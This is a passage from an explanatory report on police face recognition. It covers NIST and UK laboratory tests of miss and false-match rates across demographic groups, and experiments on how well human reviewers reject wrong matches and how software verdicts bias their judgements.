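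A moderate loss of image quality greatly increases the miss rate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best mugshot algorithm's miss rate rises by a factor of about 18, to one in 30, when it searches visa photos with a picture from a kiosk. That factor is only a rough guide, because the Federation uses a mugshot miss rate of one in 500 for the comparison, four times the rate it gives elsewhere, and does not explain the discrepancy. A kiosk picture is much better than a typical still from a shop's ceiling camera.

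Algorithms also miss more people as their enrolled photos age, especially people who were young when they enrolled. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. Some other algorithms missed far fewer.

Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face of only 32 × 24 pixels that scored highly against a picture of someone else. He also found that both misses and false matches increase as a head turns further from the camera.

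By contrast, the degraded mugshots in the experiment by Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues caused many misses at a fixed threshold but very few false matches. The difference probably depends on the algorithm and on how far the picture departs from its training images. Extremely small faces may produce meaningless scores, not just low ones.

When police search without a score threshold, a stranger can rank first because the offender's score is too low or the stranger's is too high.

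### Differences between groups in NIST's tests

NIST's first large report on demographic differences, published in December 2019, found higher false match rates for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the very young and the old, though some algorithms developed in Asia were exceptions. NIST said when it announced the report that groups differed much more in false positives than in missed matches.

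Most of that report concerned one-to-one comparisons, but it also covered searches of 1.6 million American mugshots. Price (2019) summarised the results of those searches in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. African American women had higher false positive rates, but not with every algorithm, and the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate.

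NIST still runs the one-to-one test, which compares high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then measures how the rate varies between groups. NIST uses region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, which its records do not include.

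The Federation of American Scientists calculated averages for the ten leading algorithms from these data:

- People born in West Africa had about 23 times as many false matches as people born in Eastern Europe.
- Women had about 4.6 times as many as men.
- People over 65 had about 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35.

The gaps in error rates are larger when age, sex and region of origin are combined. The top algorithm in March 2025 falsely matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation gives the ratio as 358, but warns that such narrow groups supply little data and that dividing one uncertain estimate by another adds to the uncertainty.

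A gallery search is closer to what police do than a comparison of two photos. In its December 2025 slides, NIST describes a test that searches visa-style portraits against about 728,000 border photos of people from four regions. One algorithm's false positive identification rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. Another algorithm's rate was about 19 times higher for West African women than for European women. A third algorithm's rate for every group was at most three times its rate for European women.

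In these searches, a falsely matched person usually has the same sex and region of birth as the person in the probe image. False matches between people who differ in sex or region of birth were generally at least ten times rarer. A reviewer therefore can't expect an obvious mismatch in sex or ethnicity to reveal the error.

### The test of Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software with photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, film extras and police cadets. The software searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photos, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The volunteers' photos included custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures and selfies, all sharp and with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

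Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the picture in the remaining one. It did almost equally well for every group.

The 3,914 target-absent searches went very differently. The table gives the percentage that returned someone at or above each threshold.

| Group | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
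|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Aged 21–29 | 0.7% | 5.2% | 20.0% | 44.5% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 15.7% |

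At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, which removed the inequality between groups in that type of error. But at that threshold it missed about 2% of Asian volunteers, 9% of white volunteers and 13% of Black volunteers.

False positive rates may be higher in searches of the real database than in the test. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is over a hundred times as many as the test gallery held. If the software compares the probe with each photo separately, the overall false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% under NIST's formula. The real figure also depends on who is in the database and how the software searches it.

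Wilding and Boffey report that police forces successfully lobbied to keep a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Forces were running an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the tested version of the software to 2020 and reports that Cognitec has updated it several times since.

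The Home Office, the British interior ministry, responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That may be a real improvement, but the old software also met that standard at a threshold of 0.85. At that setting, it returned a false positive in 1.2% of searches with photos of Black women and in none with photos of white people, and the laboratory judged the differences too small to be statistically significant in a test of this size. A test with a few hundred volunteers can miss a gap that would affect many people at 25,000 searches a month.

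### Why the estimates differ so much

The industry's own figures are much lower than the Federation's average of 23. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company finds a difference between racial groups of about 1.5 times. IDEMIA Public Security likewise says NIST's August 2026 results place it in the top tier for fairness in false positives. Klare gave his figure in a private communication and did not include the test, so nobody outside the company can check the groups, pictures or threshold he used. But both he and the Federation could be right, because several choices can change the ratio greatly.

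The choice of algorithm explains part of the difference. In NIST's gallery test alone, gaps ranged from under 3 times to about 200 times. The Federation also followed eight companies that had submitted several versions over the years. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps between regions, sexes and age groups, while SenseTime's had grown and the other four had mixed results. A police department can't learn how its own product performs from an average over ten algorithms, which is why NIST advises buyers to "know your algorithm".

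The threshold can matter just as much, even with the same software and photos. At a threshold of 0.70, the British software's false positive rate for Black volunteers was about 4 times its rate for white volunteers. At 0.75 it was 10 times as high, and at 0.80 nearly 140 times. The last ratio is very unstable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as itself and probably reflects a single false positive. With no threshold, every target-absent search returns someone, so the ratio is 1.

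The ACLU reported that Amazon's Rekognition software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, and that people of colour were overrepresented among those matched. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when the company recommended 99% for police work. It added that the mix of people in the mugshot gallery might explain the racial gap. The ACLU replied that an inaccurate default, with little guidance on how to change it, was itself dangerous.

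NIST's gallery test shows how the mix of photos can exaggerate or understate a gap. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her own group. Allowing for this reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The gallery contained only 10,675 West African women, so the same correction increases their 19-fold gap to about 50-fold.

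NIST also chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, to keep its groups distinct. Racial groups in the United States are more mixed, which may be one reason the gap is smaller in Klare's data. Wrongly labelled photos could also distort the comparison. If one person appears under two names, a correct match looks like a false one. The Federation notes that such mistakes may be more common in some countries' records than in others.

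The relative gap between two groups is one group's error rate divided by the other's, while the absolute gap is the difference in percentage points. Even an accurate ratio does not show how many people the errors affect. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues for looking at absolute rates. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate for Black women was ten times the rate for white men, but it was still only 0.1%. The rate for Black men was 0.025%.

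That argument works for unlocking a phone, where the software makes one comparison, but it is much weaker for a gallery search. Applied to the association's own example, with a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe, NIST's formula gives a false positive identification rate of about 10% for white men, 22% for Black men and 63% for Black women. The rate for Black women is less than 7 times the rate for white men, down from 10 times in a single comparison, but the absolute gap has grown from 0.09 percentage points to more than 50. A sensible operator would raise the threshold long before error rates got this high, but would then miss more offenders.

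The association also argues that companies are less likely to sell the weakest algorithms that NIST tests. That is reasonable, but the British police case shows that an agency can still be using a five-year-old version. The Federation argues that relative gaps on good photographs still matter for criminal investigations because they may predict large absolute gaps on bad ones.

### Searches that the benchmarks leave out

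Neither laboratory's main test uses pictures like the stills in the Williams or Dillon cases. Testers need thousands of pictures of people whose identities they know, and the Federation points out that no such collection exists for difficult surveillance conditions. NIST accepts that its photos do not cover every sort of poor image, but it tells critics that gaps in false positives appear even with good portraits, so bad photography is not their only cause. Researchers have not yet settled how poor pictures affect those gaps, which may widen or narrow depending on the algorithm.

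Misses depend more directly on the camera. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, for example, and a camera at the wrong height photographs tall or short people at an angle. These problems can make the software miss people in some groups more often, even if the algorithm would be equally accurate for all groups given equally good photos.

In a search without a threshold, every group has the same false positive identification rate, but some groups may still supply more of the wrong candidates. A false match puts the person in the gallery photo at risk and does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe image.

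The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be the top candidate when the person searched for is not in the database, assuming police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. White men would make up about 69% of the people searched for but 47% of the top candidates, while Asian men would make up 7% and 19%. Part of this imbalance arises because the test database, unlike a real custody database, had equal numbers of people from each group.

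A threshold of 0.70 made the groups' shares of top candidates more unequal but harmed fewer people. Black women rose from 4% of top candidates to 9%, but only 13% of searches returned anyone, so the number of Black women wrongly placed first fell from about four per hundred searches to about one. A department that looked only at the shares might reject the threshold even though it protects every group.

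NIST estimates the number of false positives for each group by multiplying how often police search for its members, how readily the algorithm confuses them, and how many of them are in the gallery. If arrests put a disproportionate number of Black people into a mugshot database, and police also search for Black suspects more often, the two effects multiply. The British laboratory found that the mix of people in the probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. An agency could therefore buy a nearly unbiased algorithm and still find that most of the innocent people it names to detectives are Black.

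NIST suggests setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, so that no group exceeds the intended rate. This causes some extra misses for everyone else. It does not help when police use no threshold, or lower it whenever a search returns no candidates.

The benchmarks also leave out the human reviewer. The British laboratory's test did not cover whether operators correct the software's bias. Grother treats the algorithm and the reviewer as one system, whose false alarm rate depends on both. If the person sought is not in the database and the software applies no score threshold, it still returns candidates, all of them strangers, so the system's error rate depends entirely on how often the reviewer accepts one.

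## How well people spot a wrong match without help

Psychologists have tested how well people reject wrong matches when they see only the photos, with no score or verdict from the software. Automation bias can hardly affect these answers, so most of the mistakes come from the difficulty of the task.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

In the experiment in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, participants were right about 87% of the time with faces they knew and 60% of the time with faces they did not. Someone who knows a face has seen it in many lights and from many angles. With a stranger's face, a reviewer has to guess whether a difference between two photos comes from the person or from the camera, the lighting or the years between them. Before the line-ups in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, participants sorted photos of one man from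 photos of others, and some rejected genuine photos of him because his hairstyle had changed.

The average person misjudges 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024). A few people score almost perfectly, while others do little better than chance. Accuracy also depends heavily on the photos. Merino and colleagues note that people averaged 90% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which both photos of a person were taken in the same session. They averaged only 66% on the Kent test, which pairs a passport-style photo with a less formal one taken about nine months earlier or later.

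In an experiment in *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition*, participants recognised 90.5% of matching pairs when the photos were taken on the same day, but only 76.1% when they were taken months apart. The gap had no overall effect on how often they accepted photos of two different people as a match. An old gallery photo therefore makes a reviewer more likely to miss the offender, but not necessarily more likely to accept the wrong person.

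Recognising a true match and rejecting a false one also seem to be separate skills. People who are good at one are not usually better at the other, according to *Understanding face matching* (2022). Long sessions, time pressure and lack of sleep all make people worse at rejecting false matches. An analyst with a good overall score on a face test may therefore still fail to reject an innocent candidate, especially at the end of a shift.

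### Candidate lists from a passport system

A face search makes the task harder because it selects the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image. In the line-up experiment, the average similarity score between a probe and the closest wrong face rose from 0.18 with a gallery of 500 mugshots to 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, published the first test of how well people judge candidate lists drawn from realistic working conditions. They used Cognitec software to search more than a million Australian passport photos and showed participants the eight closest faces for each applicant, in random order. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier passport photo of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant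 was absent.

In the first experiment, 36 students judged 300 lists each. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for people aged 14 to 22 and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. The two photos of each child were taken about six years apart and those of each adult nearly ten years apart, but children's faces change faster.

Random guessing among eight faces and "absent" would have been right about 11% of the time, so the students clearly got some useful information from the faces. But a student who answered "absent" to every list would have scored 50%. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (Route Fifty, 2018), an article by one of the researchers, reports that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time.

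The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with two groups of passport staff, and gave everyone 18 seconds per list. The 24 review officers, who checked such lists every day at work, were right 48.1% of the time, almost the same as the untrained people's 47.6%. The seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, were right 69.1% of the time.

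Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, but years of service made no difference in either staff group. The examiners did better because they chose fewer wrong faces, though they overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else. White and colleagues could not tell whether training or natural ability explained the advantage, and seven examiners are too few to estimate precisely how well examiners in general perform.

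These results probably overstate the problem for police analysts in one way, because analysts can take much longer than 18 seconds. They may understate it in others, because passport photos are far better than most surveillance stills and the software predates the deep neural networks that transformed face recognition. Better software can make the reviewer's task harder. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, a 2024 comparison by Clothier and colleagues found that lists from newer algorithms contained more convincing lookalikes than lists from older ones, and that examiners given the newer lists found fewer true matches and correctly rejected fewer lists that contained no match.

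White and colleagues also put the right person in half of their lists, a higher share than in real passport checks, where fraud is rare. Nobody knows how often the lists from police searches include the offender. If most offenders are missing from the gallery, the correct response to most lists is to reject every candidate.

### Long lists and small faces

Police lists are often much longer than eight faces. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, gave inexperienced and experienced reviewers lists of different lengths. With 100 candidates, both groups chose more wrong faces, found fewer right ones, took longer and felt less confident than with shorter lists. In one experiment, professional face examiners from the Australian government worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100.

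The response times suggest why this happens. Reviewers who found the right face usually did so quickly. Those who didn't find it tended to guess, often wrongly. When the right face isn't on the list, a reviewer who keeps looking is therefore likely to end up guessing. The two lists in the Robert Williams case had 243 faces each, more than twice as many as the longest list Heyer and colleagues tested.

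People are worse at matching faces when the pictures are poor. Merino and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of mugshots and gave them 15 seconds per pair to decide whether both photos showed the same person. One photo in each pair was reduced so that only 5 to 30 pixels separated the eyes. Guidance from a US forensic standards body suggests that face recognition systems work better with 64 to 128 pixels. The researchers also ran ArcFace, an open face recognition model, on the same pairs.

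| Pixels between the eyes | People: same-person pairs right | People: different-person pairs right | People: certainty | ArcFace: all pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.3% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 54.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 44.0% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 29.0% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

People's overall accuracy fell from 66.2% at 30 pixels to 50.7% at 10 and 35.9% at 5. Merino and colleagues describe the last figure as below chance, but they counted "unsure" and late answers as wrong, so participants didn't necessarily do worse than a coin toss. More worryingly, participants' certainty hardly changed until the smallest size, on a measure that gives full weight to a firm yes or no, half weight to "probably" and none to "unsure". An analyst who feels confident about a tiny, blurred face therefore has little reason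 to trust that feeling.

Between 10 and 30 pixels, ArcFace was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have corrected few of its errors and introduced many of their own. At 5 pixels, neither ArcFace nor the participants were useful. Real stills are likely to be even harder to match, because the researchers shrank clean mugshots without adding shadows, blur or a turned head.

Even experts can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. Merino and colleagues cite an older experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts were right on 94–99% of the best images and 45–54% of the worst.

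### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, match faces exceptionally well without training, and some police forces recruit them. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared them with trained forensic examiners. On White and colleagues' candidate lists, seven super-recognisers scored 76%, against 69% for the examiners and 46% for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant.

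Towler and colleagues gave a professional test of 20 difficult pairs of faces to 16 examiners, 37 super-recognisers and 106 novices. The novices included 65 London police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Accuracy was the chance of rating a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so guessing scores 50%. The examiners averaged 91.0%, the super-recognisers 88.0% and the novices 76.2%. Ten open-source neural networks averaged 87.6%.

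Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 professional pairs, compared with 1.1 hours for super-recognisers. Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 9% of the time, while super-recognisers almost never did. On another test, super-recognisers did well after seeing a pair for only two seconds, but examiners beat students only when they had 30 seconds to look.

In nearly a third of their errors, the super-recognisers declared with high confidence that two different people were the same person. The examiners made no such errors. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale, while examiners used the whole scale. Both groups had some insight into their own accuracy.

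For police, the kinds of mistakes reviewers make can matter as much as their average score. Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognisers for screening database search results, reasoning that further investigation can quickly remove their false positives. But detectives have skipped such investigation and arrested the wrong person. A detective may find it especially hard to doubt a gifted reviewer who is confident but wrong.

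### False matches at three levels of strictness

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) predicted that with stricter software settings, the remaining false matches would be rare but much harder for people to detect, because the two faces would share the features people notice. People can more easily correct a missed match when its cause is visible, such as a mask or an injury.

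Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They used four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy to compare good passport-style photos of 2,087 people, making almost nine million comparisons in all. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that would wrongly produce a match in 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million comparisons of different people.

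These four thresholds form the edges of three bands. From each band, the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people, which gave nine false matches per algorithm. They added three genuine pairs that scored above all the bands. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, one pair at a time, with no time limit and without being told the algorithm's results. They answered on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same.

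| False match rate of the band | False matches accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Response criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10% in the middle row is calculated from the sensitivity and criterion beside it. Volunteers accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs, even though the algorithms gave every genuine pair a higher score than any false pair. These figures count "not sure" answers as "different people".

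In a study by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers rejected 91.5% of false matches in the lowest band and 79% in the highest, a relative fall of about 14%. The share they wrongly accepted more than doubled. These results do not support the statement in the paper's discussion that detection of false matches fell by more than half at the strictest level.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Acceptance rates can mislead, because a reviewer could avoid every false match by rejecting every pair. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. Let H be the share of genuine pairs that people accept and F the share of false matches that they accept. The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

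d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Sensitivity, d', is zero when people accept false matches as readily as genuine ones, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The response criterion, c, is positive when people lean towards answering "different people" and negative when they lean towards "same person".

In the lowest band, z(67%) is 0.44 and z(8.5%) is −1.37, so sensitivity is 1.81 and the criterion is about 0.46. In the highest band, z(21%) is about −0.80, so sensitivity falls to 1.24 and the criterion to 0.18.

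Edakoth and colleagues interpret the lower criterion for the hardest pairs as less cautious judgement. More likely, the volunteers were equally cautious with every band and the faces in the hardest pairs looked more alike. The volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band a pair came from. The calculation also uses the same 67% for every band, so any rise in F automatically lowers the criterion, c.

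The criterion, or leaning towards one answer, would matter more in police work. Only three of each volunteer's twelve pairs showed the same person, which the researchers say may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different people". A reviewer with the volunteers' sensitivity but no leaning either way would accept about 27% of the hardest false matches, and one who hoped to find a suspect might accept more.

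The choice of algorithm also seemed to matter. In the highest band, the published values of d' and c imply that volunteers accepted about 16% of algorithm A's false matches, 17% of D's, 24% of B's and 29% of C's. Edakoth and colleagues sensibly suggest that agencies consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors before buying it, but this ranking is weak evidence for choosing between the four products because each figure is based on only three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged the same three pairs, so the estimate is precise for those pairs, but another three from the same algorithm could produce a different order.

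### Fewer false matches, but harder ones

A strict threshold still prevents far more errors than it creates. Suppose software makes a million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it returns 1,000 false matches. If reviewers accept false matches at the rates in the experiment, they will accept about 88 of these. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the software returns ten, and reviewers will accept about two.

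The stricter setting cuts the software's errors to a hundredth, but the errors that reviewers miss fall only to about a fortieth. A department that tightens its threshold can expect fewer wrong names, but its reviewers may not catch the same proportion of them.

Reviewers still see the hardest pairs when the threshold is removed, because ranking candidates by score also selects people who look alike. If comparisons are independent, the highest-scoring stranger in a gallery of N people typically has a score that about one in N comparisons between strangers would reach. In a gallery of 49 million, that score is well beyond the strictest band in the experiment. Edakoth and colleagues expected people to do even worse with such pairs, but their set of photos was too small to provide any.

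An earlier result from Towler and colleagues seems to contradict this pattern, but it is weaker evidence about strict thresholds than Edakoth and colleagues' result. For pairs of different people in the professional test, humans tended to see less resemblance when the neural networks gave higher similarity scores. If that were generally true, people should easily reject an algorithm's highest-scoring false matches. However, the test contained only seven pairs of different people, and the networks were open-source models, not commercial products. Edakoth and colleagues used 27 or more different false matches and deliberately sampled them by score.

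The experiment differed from a police search in several ways. The photos were all of good quality, which probably made them easier to compare than a surveillance still. Volunteers judged single pairs instead of working through a list. They also had no training, and specialist examiners would probably reject more of the false matches. The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so a typical false match from the same band might be easier to spot. The rise in errors from the lowest band to the highest is therefore more informative than the exact figures of 8.5% and 21%.

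### Whether people offset the algorithm's errors between groups

Algorithms often make more false matches for some groups than for others. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that, in a test with simulated video of synthetic faces, one system's false match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times its average. Human review may not reduce such gaps, because the evidence suggests that reviewers are often worse at judging the faces that software confuses.

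People generally find faces from other racial groups harder to recognise. In *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, accuracy was 75.3% for faces of participants' own race and 71.1% for faces of another race. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* found more false positives with other-race faces when people compared photos side by side. *Effects of Changes in Background Colour* reports that meta-analyses have found the same pattern in memory for faces, which matters more for witnesses than for analysts.

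In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), Dooley, Downing and colleagues gave the same questions to 545 people and several algorithms. One task was to find a person among nine faces of the same sex and similar skin type, and the correct face was always among them.

| Person in the photo | People right | Academic models right |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 55.5% | 89.9% |
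| Darker-skinned men | 73.1% | 94.1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 67.2% | 91.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 78.3% | 94.7% |

Both people and models did worst with darker-skinned women and best with lighter-skinned men. Dooley and colleagues compared the odds of a right answer and, because the estimates for people and models overlapped, concluded that their disparities are similar in size. In percentage points, people's gaps are much larger. People were about 14 points more accurate with men than with women, compared with about 4 points for the models. The commercial systems mostly made too few errors to compare.

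These numbers are only indirect evidence about false matches, because the list always included the right person, so the task didn't test whether people can reject an entire list. The photos also showed celebrities, some of whom participants may have recognised. If the lighter-skinned celebrities were better known, this would have exaggerated the gap.

White and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across all three groups, their participants were right on 52.3% of lists for non-white applicants and 48.1% for white ones. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software may have found more convincing white strangers because it had more to choose from. The researchers had not planned the comparison, but it suggests that the makeup of the gallery can matter more than a reviewer's weakness. The effect could reverse in an American mugshot gallery in which Black people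 are overrepresented.

A reviewer from the same group as the candidate may help a little. Dooley and colleagues' participants had a 4.5% advantage when choosing among nine people with their own skin type, but only a 1.0% advantage when judging a single pair. Choosing a reviewer of the same sex would not remove the gap in accuracy between men's and women's faces, because both women and men were less accurate with women's faces.

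## How the system's output changes people's judgement

To test for automation bias, researchers show people the same faces with different messages from the computer. Any difference in the answers then comes from the message. The known wrongful arrests don't allow this comparison.

In these experiments, a plain verdict such as "same person" reliably shifts people's answers. A criminal record also changed whom people picked in one experiment. Similarity scores have had little measurable effect.

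### Verdicts of "same" or "different"

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. Each volunteer judged twelve difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain the people were different to certain they were the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people". For each pair, half of them saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right half the time.

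| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (d') | Response criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |

When two faces belonged to different people, participants wrongly judged them to be the same person 25% of the time if the pair was labelled "same person", compared with 17% if it was labelled "different people". Near the middle of the certainty scale, the labels could move an answer by a full step, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces matched.

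Telling people to ignore the labels does not remove the effect. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments with 30 students each. Every student judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were unresolved. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and the other to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often the students answered correctly.

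| Instruction | Pair | Right label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the pairs | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check the pairs | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The last row matters most for wrongful arrests. When students checked the pairs, a correct "different" label hardly helped them, but a wrong "same" label cut their accuracy from 69% to 48%. A reviewer trying to catch the computer's mistakes may therefore do worse on a false match than one who sees no label.

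In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann encouraged students to trust the labels by giving feedback during the first third of the test and showing wrong labels only in the last third. For same-person pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones. For different-person pairs, it was 39 points lower, but this figure is very imprecise because each student saw only one such pair with a wrong label. Across all pairs with wrong labels, these students did significantly worse than those who had been told to ignore the labels. A long run of correct results may make a reviewer less likely to notice a wrong one.

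None of the three groups judged faces without labels. The pairs labelled "unresolved" are the closest substitute, but students may have taken that word as a hint that the pair was difficult. Both research teams had identity checks such as passport control in mind, so participants judged one pair at a time rather than searching a list.

### Whether the faces look different or only the answer changes

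Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students who trusted the labels might be attending to them instead of the faces. Such distraction should make people worse at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Howard and colleagues found no clear drop in this ability, called sensitivity. It was slightly lower with "same person" labels, but the margins of error overlapped. The response criterion, which measures how readily people answer "same", did change clearly.

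This result rules out a large loss of attention, but it does not show whether the faces looked more alike. Let x be how alike two faces look to a reviewer, who answers "same" when x is above a personal cut-off k. If a label makes every pair look more alike by an amount b, the reviewer answers "same" when

x + b > k,

which is the same condition as

x > k − b.

The second line describes a reviewer who sees the faces as before but has lowered the cut-off. Both reviewers give the same answers, so no one can tell from the answers which change took place. The distinction could matter for training, because a reviewer who has become less strict can try to be stricter, while one who sees a stronger likeness has no reason to think anything needs correcting.

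Howard and colleagues also tested whether the source of the labels mattered, by telling some volunteers that they came from a computer and others that they came from a person. More volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces (18%) than computers' (8%). Yet the labels changed the rate of wrong acceptances by 8.7 percentage points when attributed to a computer and by 8.3 points when attributed to a person.

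At least in this task, people seem to defer to an earlier answer whether it came from a person or from software. The effect may not be specific to automation, and a police department can't remove it just by having a person relay the result. An NYPD peer reviewer given a colleague's chosen candidate may be swayed about as much as someone given the software's.

### Stronger effects when the face is partly hidden

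People rely more on the computer's decision when they can see less of the face. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports two experiments by Howard's team that repeated the task with a digital mask over one face in each pair. In the first, 51 people judged unmasked pairs with random labels and 50 judged masked pairs. Another 49 judged unmasked pairs without labels.

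Without masks, people wrongly judged 16% of different-person pairs to show the same person when the pairs were labelled "different people", and 21% when they were labelled "same person". With masks, the figures were 13% and 33%. The labels' effect on the response criterion, a measure of people's bias towards answering "same" or "different", more than doubled, from 0.21 without masks to 0.45 with them.

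In the first experiment, masks also made people less accurate, but no less confident. On a scale from 0 for "not sure" to 3 for "absolutely certain", average confidence was 1.88 both with and without masks. But in the second experiment, which had 497 participants, people who judged masked faces with labels averaged 1.94 to 1.97, compared with 2.11 for people who saw neither masks nor labels. Confidence can therefore fall slightly when the face is partly hidden.

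In the second experiment, the researchers also told people how accurate the computer supposedly was. The labels shifted the criterion by 0.16 when people believed the computer was right 65% of the time, and by 0.25 when they believed it was right 95% of the time, which is closer to what a vendor with a good product would quote. Both shifts are smaller than the 0.45 in the first experiment, which suggests that reminding people that the software makes mistakes reduces its influence. The evidence is indirect, because everyone in the second experiment who judged masked faces with labels was also given an accuracy figure.

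Reviewers probably also rely on the software when a still is blurred, because missing information seems to cause the reliance. But these experiments did not test blurred stills. Blur degrades the whole face, while a mask hides part of it and leaves the rest clear.

### People working with an accurate system

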